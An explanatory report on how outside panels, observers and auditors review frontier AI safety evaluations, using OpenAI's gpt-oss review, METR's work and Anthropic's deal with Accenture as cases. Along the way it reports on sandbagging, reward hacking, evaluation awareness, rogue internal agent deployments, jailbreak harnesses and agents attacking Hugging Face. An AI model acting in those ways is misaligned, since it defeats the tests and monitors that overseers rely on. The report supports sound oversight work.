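# Independent review of frontier AI safety evaluations by panels and observers

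## What an independent review of a safety evaluation is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that train them, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and use the results to decide whether to train a model further, use it or release it. A safety evaluation is one or more of these tests. It may measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it acts against its instructions, or whether its safeguards work. In an independent review, people outside the developer judge whether the evaluation supports the developer's conclusions about safety.

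### From a test result to a decision

Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If the model is good at hacking, the developer may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If it misbehaves, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. Testing then starts again.

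The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, divides the decision about whether a model is safe enough into two stages. The developer first assesses whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with biological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore be judged "safe enough" either because it lacks the dangerous capability or because safeguards prevent its misuse.

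In an invented case of the simpler kind, a developer gives its new model 200 written questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 90 correctly. The developer has set its danger threshold at 120, the average score of working virologists, so it concludes that the model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. An outsider can accept all these numbers and still object on three points.

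An evaluation's questions may measure the wrong thing, which test designers call a problem of construct validity. A model can reproduce much of textbook microbiology without being able to guide anyone through the step where amateurs fail. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar example from computer security. In "capture the flag" exercises, the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, which may reward puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill. A test can also be too easy or too hard. If even harmless models pass it, a pass gives no warning, and if it is so hard that every model fails, it can miss a danger that already exists.

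The score of 90 is a minimum, and how much more the model could do depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Perhaps the prompts were poor, or the model refused 50 questions because of its safety training and the developer counted the refusals as failures. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two remedies. The company let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity use versions of its models with and without safety measures, and it gave several organisations access to the models' chain of thought, the written-out reasoning in which sandbagging may be visible.

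Even if the questions are good and 90 is the best the model can do, the conclusion does not follow. A novice knows far less than a virologist, so a model that scores below virologists may still help a novice a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum lists similar flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments: developers treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, select only supportive data, argue in circles from unvalidated assumptions, or assume that an attacker will not try simple tricks.

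Similar objections apply when the developer relies on safeguards. The reviewer then asks whether the testers attacked the safeguards as a real adversary would, whether they tried hard enough, and whether their failure supports the conclusion that attackers will fail. In either case, it helps to break the argument into claims that a reviewer can judge separately. For example, a reviewer of the virus test might accept that the questions cover the difficult steps but reject the inference about novices.

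### Running tests, repeating them, reviewing them, auditing the company

People use "external testing", "third-party assessment" and "audit" loosely for at least four activities. The Frontier Model Forum sorts most of them by purpose. It uses "confirmation" for work that checks the developer's own evaluation, "robustness" for work that tests the model by other methods, and "supplementation" for work in which outside experts help the developer design or run its tests. Supplementation is useful, but somebody else still has to judge the evaluation because these experts contributed to it. The Forum's members are the companies under review, and it describes practices that they use or have considered, so its classification is better evidence of vocabulary than of what any one developer does.

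An outside group that runs its own tests chooses its own tasks and criteria. METR, a nonprofit, does this for models' ability to do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research does it for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not give it. The Forum calls this open-ended assessment and groups it with adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to defeat the safeguards with techniques that malicious users might use. A result that contradicts the developer's is hard to dismiss, though it does not by itself show where the developer went wrong. If the two results agree, the agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are less alike.

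Replication, or repeating the developer's tests, is narrower. Assessors use the same prompts and scoring, usually on a few results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may find programming errors, a hidden bias in the scoring method, or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt. They need a nearly identical version of the model and a complete record of the original procedure, which they often cannot get. Even with both, some results will differ because the model's outputs vary from run to run. Replication also cannot show whether the questions measured anything relevant. A perfect rerun of the 200 virus questions would give 90 again even if they did not.

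In a methodology review, reviewers read the test designs, scoring rules, results and statistics, and judge how the developer tested and reasoned, without rerunning anything. The Forum distinguishes methodology review in the strict sense, which concerns the design of the tests, from "holistic review", which follows the argument from the results to the decision. The two overlap so much in practice that it is more convenient to use "methodology review" for both. Its weakness is the opposite of replication's. Reviewers can see that a test measures trivia, but they will probably miss a fault that arose while the test was running, because documents describe what the developer intended to do.

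OpenAI chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify. To test whether a malicious user could retrain such a model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI tried to do so itself through adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training aimed at the harmful ability. It then spent several weeks sharing the method and test records with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for not adopting the others. It had not asked the assessors to repeat the work because few groups outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure, which is a fair reason. But with no other experiments of this kind to compare against, the review would have missed any error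 that left no trace in the shared records.

An audit covers the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor might look at how the company guards its models against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and who may overrule the safety team. Model tests alone cannot answer these questions, and even a sound evaluation does no good if the people who decide on the release ignore it. The paper grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which the authors consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells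 them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the authors do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. The Forum's classification does not include auditing.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to include the analysis of an organisation, whereas a safety evaluation is a test of a model or its safeguards. An announcement that outsiders "evaluated" a developer's safety work could therefore describe almost any of these activities.

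### Panel members, cross-readers and observers

A methodology review relies on judgment, so its quality depends on how the reviewers organise the judging. Research funders have worked on that problem for much longer than AI developers, and three of the roles they use also apply to reviews of AI safety evaluations.

A panel is a group of reviewers who judge the same evidence and produce a joint result. Each member first gives an individual rating, before learning what the others think, and the group then combines or discusses these scores to reach a consensus rating. *IHI JU Independent Observer's Report* (Hayes, 2025) describes an ordinary example from the Innovative Health Initiative, a European partnership that funds health research. Sixty-two evaluators judged 39 proposals. Each read between two and six proposals alone over about two and a half weeks, then met the others by video to agree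 on comments and scores. In AI, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and to score how much the models would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. OpenAI mentions neither a discussion nor a joint score, so it uses "panel" in a looser sense than is usual in research funding.

A cross-reader checks an assessment written by someone else against the evidence or against other assessments. Baimpos, Dittel and Borissov (2020) studied this practice in FET-Open, a European programme for highly interdisciplinary research. One group of experts assessed the proposals remotely and drafted comments. A new group with broader expertise then read the proposals and the remote experts' reports before meeting to discuss them. The AI equivalent would be a biologist from outside the panel who checks whether the ratings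 in the panel's draft fit the developer's data.

An observer watches how the others work and reports on the process, but does not rate the model. In the health call, Hayes observed 17 consensus discussions and 16 cross-readings, read a sample of the written assessments, and recommended clearer scoring terms. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outsider who works inside the developer for a period with some of the access that staff have. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will do this at Anthropic.

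The European Commission routinely uses these roles when it evaluates research proposals. Under its *Experts roles and tasks*, at least three experts normally write individual reports on each proposal. A moderator then leads them to a consensus report, which records any dissenting views, and a panel review checks that the different groups applied the criteria consistently. The Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2024), the standard briefing for experts in the EU's main research programme, describes the same sequence. It adds cross-reading of proposals with equal scores as a panel task, not a formal role like evaluator or observer, and states that observers "do not evaluate proposals". The previous programme, Horizon 2020, also used observers, as Shift2Rail's *Report of independent Observer* (2018) shows. An observer wrote in EU-Rail's *Observer Report* (2023) that the purpose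 of observers is to verify that evaluators follow the stated procedures in practice.

The grant-review procedure is easier to carry over to AI than the conditions it runs under. A grant panel compares many proposals that answer the same call, and the Commission, which is not competing for the money, runs the process. An AI review often concerns a single model, and the developer under review supplies the documents. OpenAI also approves what its outside assessors publish.

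### Why reviewers can agree and be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which different reviewers, or different panels, give the same evidence the same rating. If one panel finds a claim well supported and another, with the same file, finds it unsupported, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer's result depended on which panel it got. Sometimes reviewers who hold the same opinion give different ratings because they understand the rating terms differently. Hayes noticed that evaluators occasionally swapped "serious weakness" and "significant weakness", and that "adequate" could be read as praise or criticism, although the template placed it just above "poor".

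High reliability does not guarantee accuracy. If each of five reviewers misjudges a claim one time in five, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 6 times in 100. But if the error is in the file they all read, and one file in five has such an error, the panel will agree on the wrong answer 20 times in 100, whether it has five reviewers or fifty.

Reviewers of an AI evaluation can easily make the same errors. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaved well because it recognised the test, every reviewer of the transcripts sees the same good behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean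 much outside the specific settings of the test. Reviewers may also share blind spots because the field consists of a few dozen organisations. Discussion can push them further toward agreement. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. They are writing about developers' staff, but the same could happen on a review panel.

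Agreement after a discussion is thus weak evidence of reliability, and it is better to compare individual ratings or the results of separate panels. None of these comparisons will expose a fault in the file that all the reviewers share. Finding such a fault requires different evidence, from repeating a test or running a new one.

A full methodology review, with an observer present throughout, takes these steps:

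1. Agree with the developer on the question, the timetable and the access.
2. Choose the reviewers and check their independence.
3. Split the safety argument into claims and read the evidence for each.
4. Record individual ratings.
5. Discuss the differences, adopt consensus ratings and note any dissent.
6. Give the draft to a cross-reader.
7. Remove confidential material, publish the report and follow up its recommendations.

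## Setting the question, the timing and the access

Nobody can answer the question "is the model safe?" because it does not specify which harm is at issue, who might cause it or how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers need a question that specifies the threshold of danger, the threat, the version of the model and the decision that depends on the result. It is best to start with the decision. The UK AI Security Institute reports that France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access to determine first what matters for the decision.

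Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the model's weights at all. It could not withdraw them later or add safeguards to copies that others had downloaded. The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with what they could do without it.

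*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the desired answers), the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss but cannot build a model of that level from scratch. The researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's model card, the document it published with the release, gives scores for the released version, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable.

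With these terms defined, the question is whether such an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Methodology reviewers judge only whether OpenAI's tests would have revealed this. Their view of the tests, favorable or not, does not imply a position on whether the model is dangerous or should be released.

The terms can also change during a review. One of OpenAI's questions was whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company at first compared it mainly with one open model, DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. These two performed well enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The comparison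 is fair, since an attacker can download those models too. But it allows a model to pass because its competitors have become more dangerous, so reviewers should not accept it as an answer to whether a model reaches the "High" threshold.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss fine-tuning tests

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its adversarial fine-tuning. METR later described its part, in a text that OpenAI had the right to approve.

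OpenAI's rules allowed a recommendation only if it would improve elicitation or add evaluations, concerned catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. The time limit kept the reviewers to changes that could still affect the release, but it also excluded slower work, however important. For example, a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model would measure the "High" threshold more directly than any written test, but nobody can recruit, supervise and score novices in under three weeks. A limit like this makes sense for recommendations but does harm if it also covers findings, because reviewers who think the only adequate test takes six months need a way to report that.

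OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of evaluations after fine-tuning. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, not gpt-oss. The reviewers then had a one-hour question-and-answer session with Wallace and colleagues. After the reviewers had made their recommendations, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b that took account of them.

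This order makes sense because the designers can still change the tests after an early review, as OpenAI did. The Frontier Model Forum considers methodology reviews most valuable at that stage for the same reason. The drawback is that METR based its recommendations on another model's results. It checked the published paper afterwards, but a fault specific to the gpt-oss runs would have arisen after METR's main review of the evidence.

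METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Of the 17, seven concerned elicitation, six concerned additional evaluations, three were requests for information, and one proposed a mitigation, which an earlier version of OpenAI's rules had allowed.

Several recommendations dealt with ProtocolQA, a test in which OpenAI gives the model 108 laboratory procedures that each contain a serious error, describes the failed result and asks for a correction. OpenAI's o3, a model close to the "High" threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. The finding that a model was below "High" could therefore depend heavily on a single test. METR asked for robustness checks on the test and for fine-tuning on similar material, since a model without such practice might score low only because its abilities had not been elicited.

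OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of one test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It also had o3 insert errors into biology protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. It added a new test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, so that models could not recall the answers or find them by web search. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below the expert baselines on both tests.

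METR's review did not cover the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the defined attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result for others to develop further. OpenAI asked whether its reasons for the thresholds were clear and whether the evidence came from adequate elicitation, but not whether those reasons were valid.

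OpenAI's criteria for classifying a model as "High" were not clear. METR had asked for them, and this was the only one of its urgent recommendations that it considered unfinished. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning or procedure behind them. Without the thresholds, a reviewer can judge whether a test brings out the model's full ability, but not whether the score falls below the threshold. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged between releases. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share any updated threshold with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use it.

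### When a recommendation counts as adopted

According to METR, OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table adds up to 8: five on elicitation, two on additional evaluations and one request for information. Readers can't resolve this discrepancy from the model card, because OpenAI reports a combined figure there for all the reviewers. It says that 11 of 22 recommendations were adopted, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent.

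The difference probably comes from one item, the request for clear "High" criteria, though neither organisation says so. OpenAI lists it as implemented, having edited the paper and explained why it kept ProtocolQA. METR lists it as partially addressed because the criteria remained unpublished.

Even the count of 8 depends on a generous reading. METR had asked for plots, in both biology and cybersecurity, of how scores change when the model gets more computing power during the test. It counted this as done, although it says OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation. A stricter count would be 7. OpenAI says it added plots in both fields. OpenAI also lists best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts, as both adopted and declined, because it tried the technique in cybersecurity evaluations but declined to apply it to all evaluations. Its list of adopted recommendations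 has only ten entries, against a stated eleven, so one entry presumably covers two.

A developer and its reviewers can disagree in good faith about whether a recommendation was adopted, because "adopted" has no fixed meaning. They can agree on one before they start. Each recommendation should come with a test of completion, such as "one plot for every biology and cybersecurity evaluation, in the published paper". Its status can then be done, partly done, answered without a change, or declined with reasons. The developer proposes a status, the reviewers assign their own, and the report gives both where they differ. The report should also name the unfinished items, because a total doesn't show how important they are. Eight of 17 recommendations sounds worse than five of six urgent ones, and a reader couldn't learn from either figure that the missing item was the threshold.

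### Before a release or at fixed dates

A review before release can still influence the developer's decision. Once a model's weights are public, a later review cannot undo the release. But the release date limits the time reviewers have, and a review of only the final model does not cover the months when a company may already be using the model internally.

METR has tried a different timetable. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole periodically, instead of a single model, and to combine the assessments into industry-wide reports. METR published the pilot in May 2026 as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

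In the pilot, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how robust they could make it. METR divided this question into means (which harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also supplied confidential information about the models' abilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies had approved which confidential facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication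 but had no right to approve it.

A common window makes it harder for a company to pick a moment when its newest model looks harmless. It also limits the findings to that period, so the assessment does not cover a model that a company finished on 17 March. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Two features weaken this kind of review. No release depended on the result, so a company could read an unwelcome conclusion and carry on. The companies could also withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the disclosures. METR acknowledges this, but a reader who sees four companies named still cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. Requiring the report to name every company that started would fix that, but perhaps fewer would volunteer.

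Brundage and colleagues propose timing audits according to how quickly the subject of the audit changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of deployed systems automatically. Every certification would state the model version, safety configuration and form of deployment it depends on, and which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. For an open-weight model, conclusions about what attackers could do also depend on the fine-tuning methods available at the time, which may improve even though the weights stay the same.

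### What each level of access allows a reviewer to conclude

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link the strength of an audit's conclusions to the auditors' access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's numerical scores for possible next words. White-box access gives auditors the complete model, including its weights.

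| Level | Time and typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, safety filters that auditors can switch off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; practice that departs from the documents; any intentional concealment |
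| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
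| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection; compromised hardware supply chains |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could not conclude that the system is unable to assist, because better elicitation might have produced a different result. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that the company's internal evaluations gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its own release procedure. An auditor needs AAL-3 to state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At AAL-4, that statement should hold even if the company tries to cheat.

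The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain. An AAL-1 engagement might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. The authors thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. If large investments began soon, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

METR's gpt-oss review does not fit this scale neatly. The listed materials include documents and transcripts but not access to the model, so the review lacked the testing that characterises AAL-1. Yet METR received details of the training data that an AAL-1 auditor might not. METR properly limited its conclusions to the method. The Frontier Risk Report is also hard to place, because its company-wide information resembles AAL-2 but its assessment window was only a month.

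Reviewers can start from the sentence they hope to write and ask for the access that would justify it. If a company refuses without adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, and to take disputes quickly to an independent mediator. Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill may be unable to do either, but they can insist that the report record the request and the refusal. Brundage and colleagues also call for secure test environments in which the developer cannot watch the auditors' tests, because a developer that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them.

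### Matching the test setup to the claim

Even with full access, a reviewer learns little if the tests do not suit the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) deals mainly with the harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model. To claim that a model's abilities have a certain limit, evaluators need the strongest credible harness and the budget a capable user would reasonably have. To claim that one model outperforms another, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To claim that safeguards hold, they need to test them against the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question, including any harness that adversary would build.

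The playbook's examples show how much a test's setup can affect its findings. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. In the Institute's test of GPT-5.5, experts found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and built a harness that reused it across all the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts would have supported a claim only about unsophisticated attackers.

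Scores can also be too high. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking (exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring) and these were excluded. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when led to understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples, which makes the good result harder to interpret.

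OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the claim, the tasks, the exact system and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation method and the checks for distortions like these. A methodology reviewer can ask the developer for the same details before starting. With that practice in place, two requests that METR made urgently in 2025, for refusal rates and for the effect of extra computing power, would have been routine.

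The playbook comes from OpenAI, whose own models are under test. Some of its advice runs against the company's interest, since stronger elicitation makes a model look more dangerous. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding tool, which is sensible provided that Codex does not become the only setup. The playbook leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, so it offers little guidance on a question like the one in METR's pilot.

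### Terms to settle before work starts

The developer and the reviewers should agree in writing on:

1. The decision, who will make it, and the last day on which the review can still change it.
2. The threshold, in a form that the reviewers can see and that nobody may alter once results exist.
3. The attacker's skill, data and budget, and which better-equipped actors the review leaves out.
4. The exact model version, its safeguards and any models for comparison. If the early evidence comes from another model, they should also set the date on which the reviewers will see results for the right one.
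5. The claim that each test has to support, with the minimum harness and budget.
6. The scope and deadline for recommendations, and a place in the report for serious objections that fall outside them.
7. The documents, model access and interviews that the reviewers will get, how quickly the developer will answer questions, and how the report will record a refusal.
8. The strongest conclusion that this access could justify, as a complete sentence.
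9. The meaning of "adopted", the test of completion for each recommendation, and who assigns the status.
10. The changes to the model, its safeguards or known attack methods that would void the conclusion, and the date of any repeat review.
11. Whether a party may withdraw, whether the report will say so, and who may remove text before publication.

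## Choosing the reviewers and protecting their independence

A developer can make a favourable review more likely, without telling anyone what to write, by appointing people who already think well of it or who need its goodwill for their next project. These reviewers may be honest and still give the company the benefit of the doubt in close cases, which are common in safety arguments. The strength of this bias depends on who appoints and pays the reviewers, and on what they can later gain or lose from the company.

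### Who appoints the reviewers

So far, developers have usually appointed their own reviewers. Anthropic chose Accenture, METR and SecureBio in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's selection in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but criticises the terms. This arrangement is quick because the developer holds the evidence and can share it without a new law or court order.

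It also leaves the reviewers in a weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. It could have refused the job, but OpenAI could then have released the model without SecureBio's evaluation or found a less demanding evaluator.

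*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines a related kind of review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own policy on severe risks. It finds that these reviews can improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also cost money, put confidential information at risk and may damage the company's reputation, although practices from other industries can reduce these problems. Since these problems mostly affect the company, it has a reason to pick a reviewer who charges little, asks for few documents and writes a mild report.

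The paper offers "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" answers to six questions: who reviews, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development, and when the review takes place. A company can choose different levels for different questions. If it hires a respected reviewer but supplies very little information, it benefits from the reviewer's reputation without receiving much scrutiny.

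When a government appoints the reviewers, the developer can no longer select sympathetic ones or drop those who were hard on it last time. The European Commission already appoints the reviewers for its research grants. But grant applicants submit their proposals voluntarily, whereas a developer may prefer to keep its test records private, so the government also needs a legal right to see them. Governments also have their own interests, and one that wants its national companies to beat foreign ones may not welcome an alarming report. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. His warning applies as much to a single government agency as to a few companies.

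Alternatively, a public body can accredit private reviewers and let developers choose among them. Accreditation keeps out incompetent reviewers and those with obvious conflicts of interest. But accredited reviewers still compete for developers' business, and a strict reviewer may lose it to a lenient one. The accrediting body can prevent this by assigning reviewers itself, at random or in rotation.

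### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the Commission may conduct an evaluation if the information it has gathered from the company is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. The experts may come from the scientific panel that Article 68 establishes. All of the experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Panel members must also publicly declare their interests.

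Read strictly, the independence rule would probably exclude anyone now under contract to a developer, so it is tougher than most of the companies' own arrangements. But the Commission decides when to use this power. According to NPR, the Act recommends but does not require that large developers use third-party evaluators for routine reviews.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI chose all four assessors itself.

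NPR reported at the time of the signing that no law required third-party evaluations. Anyone planning a review should check whether that is still true under current state law, beginning with Illinois SB 315. California legislators have considered forms of accreditation. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage, which would create equally strong incentives to seek a review and to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same session, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

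### Payment

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work. The company acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It told the press that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent. In the meantime, it plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

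Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, so being paid by the company under review does not by itself disqualify a reviewer. A fixed fee, due whatever the reviewer concludes, removes some of the pressure on the current review, but the reviewer still wants to keep the client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as evidence that financial dependence undermines oversight. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services.

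METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, which cover the cost of running OpenAI's models. METR used the credits for experiments and to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it could not treat them as income. But they are a large favour that OpenAI can decline to repeat. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' products gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

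Few organisations can afford to work unpaid. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which a university laboratory or a small biosecurity group is unlikely to match. If reviewers had to refuse payment, most candidates would drop out.

Tech Policy Press proposes that developers instead pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. A fund breaks the link between a company and its reviewer, as long as the companies do not decide who gets the money. All the contributors might still prefer lenient reviewers, so they should not have a majority on the fund's board either.

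### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. The two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

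On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. According to AFP, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture does not meet the condition on other business.

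Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that do not mention the conflict. Anthropic's announcement makes a case for Accenture's competence by citing the firm's experience helping businesses and governments use AI in many industries, which Anthropic expects to inform the evaluations. Anthropic also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators without this conflict, and has since done so.

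Accenture has a customer's reason to look for faults in Claude, because its clients will complain if Claude misbehaves. But it would rather learn about those faults privately, because a public finding that Claude is unsafe would hurt the consulting practice it has built around Claude. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, does the evaluation work. This separation helps only if the pay and promotion of Faculty's staff do not depend on how much the rest of the firm earns from Claude.

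By October, Anthropic had adopted requirements that were a poor fit for Accenture. Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no stake in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so whether it "depends" on Anthropic is debatable. Faculty's evaluation team more clearly depends on Anthropic, which pays for the team's work.

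### Shares, repeat work and later jobs

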